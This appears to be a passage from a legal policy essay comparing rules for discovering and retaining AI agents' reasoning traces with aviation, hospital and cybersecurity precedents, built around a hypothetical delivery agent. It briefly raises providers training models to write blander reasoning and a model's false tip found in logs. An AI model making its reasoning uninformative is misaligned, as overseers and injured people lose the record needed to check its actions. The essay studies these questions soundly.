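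Under a separate provision, 49 U.S.C. 1154, claimants normally can't use discovery to get the recording or the unpublished parts of the transcript. A judge can read the transcript in private and release more of it if a party needs it for a fair trial, and can release the audio if the transcript isn't enough. The judge must then limit use of the released material to that case, and any of it that becomes evidence stays under seal. Section 1154 also keeps the Board's report out of lawsuits for damages, although the Board's regulations let parties use its investigators' factual reports.

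After a plane crash, claimants still have the published transcript, the maintenance records, the wreckage and the testimony of any surviving crew. They can also seek flight data recorder readings, such as speed and altitude, because the restrictions cover only voice and video. The agent log resembles those readings, so the aviation model is no reason to withhold it.

The privacy reasons for protecting cockpit recordings apply less to a model's reasoning. The law protects pilots, who are recorded while they work, and families, who don't want to hear a relative's last words on television. A model has no such privacy to protect, and a judge can have any private details about users or patients blacked out.

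A reasoning trace also differs from a cockpit recording as evidence because it contains only what the model wrote, whereas a cockpit microphone picks up an alarm even if the pilots don't mention it.

The bigger problem is that AI has no equivalent of the Board. Air crash victims can accept limits on the recording partly because a public body has heard all of it and must publish what is relevant. If Congress restricted traces in the same way without creating such a body, the clinic would depend on what the haulier and provider chose to tell it.

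Full access also doesn't help investigators if the recording is gone. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane shortly after take-off. The plane landed safely, but its voice recorder held only two hours of sound and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the audio of the accident. Congress responded that year by requiring recorders that hold 25 hours.

### Hospital safety reports

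The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the analysis of an accident but not the original record. Hospitals can report mistakes to patient safety organisations, which collect reports from many hospitals and look for patterns. The Act makes the reports and analyses prepared for this purpose privileged, so an injured patient usually can't obtain them or use them in court. The exceptions are narrow and include one for evidence of a crime.

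The privilege does not cover the patient's medical chart or other original records, and a hospital can't make a chart privileged by sending a copy to a safety organisation. It also does not necessarily cover incident reports that other laws require. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold reports that state law required it to keep.

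The trace of the delivery run is more like the chart, because the agent produced it while doing the job. If the haulier's engineers wrote an analysis for an outside safety organisation explaining why the agent exceeded cooling limits, that would be closest to a protected report. Under this model, the clinic could get the trace but not the analysis.

However, the arrangement would disadvantage the clinic more than it disadvantages a patient, because a nurse who gave the wrong dose can testify and an agent can't. If the provider has since retired the model, the engineers' reruns may be the only evidence of how it behaved. A law that copied the Patient Safety Act would need to keep the results of those reruns available, even if it protected the engineers' opinions about them.

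Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a comparison with the EU's Regulation 376/2014 on aviation safety. It requires reports of some events and invites reports of others, and it has the names of the people involved removed. It generally shields those who report from punishment for honest mistakes, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. A similar rule could protect a dispatcher who admits that she approved the nine-hour route without reading it. She has a reason to keep quiet because she could lose her job, a risk the agent doesn't face.

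## Which rule would serve injured people and safety best?

In the delivery case, the provider deletes the raw trace on day 30 and the clinic sues on day 45, so no rule about access would let the clinic read the sentence on cooling time. How long someone must keep a trace therefore matters at least as much as who may read it. Ordinary discovery with a compulsory retention period would probably help injured people most, and it would take little away from investigators. It would also expose more private data, and it could fail if companies respond by making traces less informative.

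The table shows what would happen to the sentence under five possible rules. It assumes the trace has survived, except where companies have no duty to keep traces.

| Rule | Who sees the sentence | When | For what use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discovery | The clinic's lawyers and experts, then probably the jury | After the clinic sues | Proving carelessness or a defective design |
| Privilege for traces | The provider's staff | Whenever they choose | Improving the model |
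| No duty to keep traces | Nobody after day 30 | Before then, if the provider's staff look | Improving the model |
| Protection that yields to need | A judge, then the clinic if it shows need | After the clinic sues and the judge reads the trace | The issue on which the clinic showed need |
| Split system | A public investigator, if one takes the case | Soon after the accident | Finding the cause, with little or no use at trial |

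### Ordinary discovery

Treating traces like other business records has the most support. K&L Gates says this rule already applies to AI material. Robbins, who writes mainly about users' chats, thinks judges can protect sensitive AI records as they protect private diaries, which have no privilege of their own. Judges can black out passages, restrict who reads the rest, or read a document privately before deciding whether it must be disclosed. Cen and colleagues want courts to give claimants access more readily than they do now.

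This rule gives the clinic its best chance of proving a defect. Cen and colleagues found that when courts ordered disclosure, it often revealed clear flaws in the system and led to a settlement. But ordinary law gives judges a lot of discretion. Courts refused access to the source code of TrueAllele, the DNA program, in 21 of the 24 proceedings where one side asked for it. A single trace is much less sensitive than a product's source code, so the clinic should have a better chance of getting it, though no guarantee.

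Discovery does not directly hinder investigations, because it does not stop the provider's engineers or a regulator from reading the reasoning traces. It may help them, because a claimant's expert has a reason to doubt the company's explanation. Anthropic at first took its models' statements about a simulated internet too literally, and an opposing expert might have challenged that reading sooner.

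The incident trace costs little to review, and a judge can order users' details removed from it. Larger requests cost more, but the judge doesn't have to make the company pay the whole cost. In *Zubulake*, the court first had the bank restore a sample of its backup tapes to see whether they contained anything useful. It then allowed further restoration and made the plaintiff pay part of the cost.

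### A privilege for traces

No prominent figure seems to advocate a privilege for the reasoning of a company's agent. Sam Altman's "AI privilege" would protect what users tell a chatbot. The privacy scholar Peter Swire would go less far, saying in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* that a privilege is worth exploring when a company clearly announces that its chatbot is acting as a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege would not cover an agent that plans deliveries.

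A closer model comes from cybersecurity. In 2016, the law professor Jeff Kosseff proposed privileging companies' communications with security professionals, both before and after an attack. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) object that such a broad privilege would tempt companies to involve consultants in producing ordinary computer logs so that opponents in a lawsuit could not get them.

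The same trick would be easier with an agent. If reasoning were privileged but the agent log were not, the haulier could tell its agent to write temperature warnings in its reasoning instead of the log. An ordinary safety record would then be secret because of where the agent wrote it.

Claimants can sometimes pursue a case without seeing how software reached its result. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the claimants allege that an insurer used an algorithm to cut off care for elderly patients. The insurer replied that the algorithm only guided its decisions. Its policies had promised that doctors would make those decisions, and the claim for breach of that promise went ahead. The clinic could also rely on a promise to keep the medicines cold. The clinic would have more trouble proving that the agent had the information it needed and that a simple check would have stopped the delivery.

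If traces were kept out of court, investigators would depend on the provider's goodwill unless the law made an exception for them. The rule would also raise a fairness problem that the International Center for Law & Economics identifies with users' chats. It is hard to justify withholding records from a court while the provider can study them for its own business. A provider that reads traces to improve its product has a weak argument that they are too confidential to show someone the product has injured.

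### No duty to keep traces

American law already lets most companies delete traces until they expect a claim. Letting them delete traces after that point too would go much further, and people who favour short retention do not generally ask for it. Their main argument for short retention is privacy. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says that companies that really cared about users' privacy would not collect so much data in the first place.

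The International Center for Law & Economics describes how a provider can run a model without seeing the user's text, by using a trusted execution environment, which isolates data while a computer processes it. Courts generally can't order a company to produce something it has no means of reading.

This rule protects private data best, because a deleted trace can't leak. It also costs the least to run. But it does worst on the other questions. The clinic could never get the trace, and investigators could use it only if they arrived before the deletion. Anthropic discovered its model's false homicide tip 72 days after the event, and only because it still had the logs.

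Privacy and access conflict less if the provider's customer holds the readable copy of the trace. A provider could run the model in an isolated environment, return the raw trace to the haulier and keep nothing. The clinic could then request the trace from the haulier, which it is already suing, and the provider's staff would never have seen it. The big American providers would probably resist, since they already withhold raw reasoning from their customers.

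### Protection that yields to need

Several existing rules and proposals, none designed for agents' traces, protect material until the other side shows a need for it. Civil courts treat a represented party's own work product this way, as Roth and Wexler point out. In 2020, the Sedona Conference suggested a cybersecurity privilege that would work the same way. Ward, a lawyer writing for Ifrah Law, cites a 2007 article by Matthew Werner that proposed a qualified privilege for search queries. In California, according to Tyson & Mendes' *From Novelty to Evidence*, judges must weigh how seriously a request invades someone's privacy against the need for the material. They may order redactions or read the material privately first.

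In the delivery case, the provider would send the trace to the judge. The clinic would argue that no other record shows whether the system had connected the route's length with the cooling limit. If the judge agreed, the clinic would receive the relevant passage, without any lines about the haulier's other customers.

The clinic must explain why it needs a text it has never read, which is hard to do. The judge also reads without help and could miss something important. A line such as "cooling lasts 16 hours" looks harmless to a judge who doesn't know that the true figure is six, but an expert for the clinic would spot the mistake at once. Private review is also slow. At ten minutes each, 400 traces would take a judge about 67 hours.

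A judge could presume need whenever the agent's own action caused the injury. That would remove most of the difficulty, but the incident run would then be treated almost as it is in ordinary discovery with redactions. Protecting traces unless a party shows need makes more sense for the other runs in a sample, which may contain private details about customers who have nothing to do with the lawsuit and can't object.

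### Full access for investigators, limited use at trial

American aviation law already gives accident investigators the whole cockpit recording but restricts its use in lawsuits. A similar rule for agents would let an investigator read everything but let the clinic see much less. Ezell and colleagues support the broader access for investigators, as they want developers and deployers to be prepared to share fuller logs after an incident, but they do not ask courts to restrict what claimants can use.

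Schwarcz and colleagues offer the most complete proposal, although it concerns cyberattacks. They would create a privilege for what a company writes while responding to an attack, and the company would keep the privilege even if it shared the material with insurers or regulators. They also suggest a rule against using the response as evidence of fault, similar to Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which stops a claimant from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner was careless. In return, companies would have to disclose more about serious attacks. In the more ambitious version, companies would also have to preserve server logs, disk images and other raw evidence and give them to claimants' lawyers in discovery.

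If lawmakers copied this for agents, the haulier could withhold its engineers' report on the spoiled delivery, but the clinic would get the trace because it is raw evidence, like a server log. The best-developed split system would therefore leave the trace itself under ordinary discovery rules. Schwarcz and colleagues do not propose the harsher rule of keeping the trace from claimants as well.

The harsher version would leave most injured people worse off, because a public investigator would examine only the most serious accidents. The clinic's loss is too small to be covered even by California's incident-reporting law. If the restriction covered every trace but investigators took only a few cases, the clinic would get neither the trace nor a public explanation.

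*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests a gentler way to divide access: giving people different views of the same record. An auditor might see the permissions, software versions and full history of a run. An injured person might see only the action that affected them, who was responsible and how to challenge it. Every view would carry the same identification number, so nobody could give different people inconsistent accounts. The clinic could start with such a view, but it would still need the reasoning text if it claimed the design was defective.

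Even a basic way to challenge an agent's action is hard to find. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only one clearly described a way to contest an action. Companies may have procedures that they don't publish.

### How companies respond to disclosure risk

The best evidence of how companies behave when opponents may read their records comes from cybersecurity. Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others. After a court ordered Capital One in 2020 to hand over a report on a cyberattack, many of the lawyers became less confident that they could keep such reports secret.

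None of the 23 lawyers who advised hacked companies always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. When investigators did write reports, the lawyers often edited them heavily, and one lawyer asked for no adjectives or adverbs. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes a law firm's blog that advised companies to consider not having a report.

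Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that this made companies less safe. A technician who joins the company a year later has nothing to consult, and managers are less likely to pay for a repair that nobody recommended in writing.

Nearly all the lawyers also advised their clients to hire investigators through a contract that included the law firm, because this strengthened the claim to secrecy. For the same reason, several preferred investigators who had never worked for the client, although a newcomer had to learn the network in the middle of an emergency. Secrecy was still unreliable. Wilson Sonsini's *Court Orders Production of Data Breach Forensic Report* (2021) describes a hacked law firm that had to hand over a forensic report, although it argued that its usual security company had run a separate investigation for business purposes. In *Privilege Under Pressure*, the blogger Dissent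 (2025) relays two lawyers' advice to assume that no privilege covers communications with forensic investigators.

By contrast, companies usually can't keep the results of routine security tests done before an attack from an opponent in a lawsuit, yet most of the people interviewed thought that this rarely stopped companies from testing. Preventing an attack mattered more to them than avoiding a damaging document. But some lawyers did tone down alarming findings.

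A reasoning trace is more like a routine test than a report written after an attack. The agent generates the trace as it works, and engineers use it to find faults. An attack report exists only if someone decides to write it, and it will mostly describe what went wrong. Discovery is therefore unlikely to make companies stop using traces, but it may well make them delete traces sooner.

This comparison supports only a cautious prediction. The interviews show what some lawyers and investigators do but not how common each practice is, and Schwarcz and colleagues did not interview companies' own general counsel. Comparable evidence about AI agents is hard to find. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of stored transcripts in 2026, so the risk of discovery has not stopped at least one provider from keeping large numbers of them. But that example does not show what other companies do, or what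 Anthropic would have kept if it had feared lawsuits more.

tianpan.co's *Your Agent Transcripts Are Discoverable, and Legal Never Signed Off* already advises engineers to keep records of an agent's actions for at least a year and delete its reasoning as soon as the business can manage without it. In the post's example, an agent suspects a customer of abusing a refund policy, considers refusing the refund, and decides to consult a person instead. A hostile lawyer could read out the suspicion and leave out the decision. The company could ask the judge to let the jury hear both, so the danger is smaller than the post suggests, but a cautious company might still prefer to delete the reasoning.

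According to the post, a record of actions can also help the company, for example by proving that its agent had a spending limit and referred irreversible decisions to a person. This gives companies a reason to keep good records, but if they can choose which ones to keep, they will prefer those that make them look good. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers were more willing to request a report when the hacked company's security had been good. Requiring companies to keep records of every run for a fixed period would prevent this selection.

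A duty to keep the raw reasoning text would not stop a provider from training its models to write shorter or blander reasoning. It would preserve whatever the model wrote, even if that was uninformative, so lawmakers would have to regulate training separately.

### Does discoverability punish companies for recording?

A haulier that keeps every trace can learn more from an accident than one that keeps none, but it also gives anyone who sues it a stronger case. If this happens often, careful companies will decide to record less. This is the main objection to making traces discoverable, and the cybersecurity interviews show that it is realistic.

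How much it matters depends on what the records are worth to the company. In an invented example, the haulier faces nine claims a year. Keeping traces makes five of them $60,000 more expensive and the other four $40,000 cheaper, adding $140,000 a year to its legal costs. If the traces help engineers prevent one $400,000 loss every two years, they save $200,000 a year and are worth keeping. If they prevent one only every four years, they save $100,000 a year and the haulier would do better to delete them. A company that learns a lot from its traces may therefore keep them despite the legal risk.

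A privilege would remove the legal risk of keeping traces by taking the evidence away from injured people. A minimum retention period would instead remove the advantage a company gets from keeping nothing. Storage costs little at the haulier's scale, so the main drawback is the risk to privacy. A thief who broke into a provider would get about six times as many traces if it kept them for six months rather than 30 days. Robbins favours short default retention for users' chats for much the same reason.

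If lawmakers extended the retention period only for runs that cause damage or a complaint, they would also have to apply the rule to the provider. When the haulier learned on day 1 that the medicines had spoiled, it would send the run's identification number to the provider, which would have to keep that trace. The provider could delete almost everything else on schedule. Agents whose harm can take months to notice, such as those that screen job applicants, would need a longer period from the start. Lawmakers would have to set that period without knowing what the disputes will be about. Companies already face this difficulty when they set retention policies. ComplexDiscovery observes that those policies determine years in advance which questions people can use a record to answer.

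Protective orders are a weaker reply to the objection. They can keep a trace from competitors and the public, and can limit how many people read about a customer's private affairs, but they do not reduce what the haulier pays if the trace helps the clinic win. The lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed worried most about claimants using a report in a lawsuit, which a protective order still allows.

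An adverse inference would change the calculation more directly. Suppose that in the example, a missing trace made each of the nine claims $20,000 more expensive. Keeping no traces would then cost the haulier $180,000 a year, more than the $140,000 for keeping them, so it would keep them even if its engineers never read one. But federal judges can currently draw that inference from lost electronic evidence only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Lawmakers would have to impose a similar penalty for breaking the retention rule, whatever the company intended.

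The penalty should fall on the company that could have kept the trace. If the provider ignored the haulier's request, it would be unfair to draw an inference against the haulier. An inference against the provider would have no effect if the clinic had not sued it, so a fine would work better in that situation.

Cen and colleagues suggest another use for adverse inferences. A company that cares greatly about secrecy could accept one instead of handing over the evidence. If the clinic had sued the provider, the provider might have kept the trace to itself by agreeing that the jury should assume the agent had compared the two figures. That could save both sides a long argument about trade secrets. But a provider will be most willing to make this offer when the trace is more damaging than the assumption, for example if it also showed that the agent had ignored the limit on earlier deliveries.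 The judge should therefore read the trace before accepting the offer.
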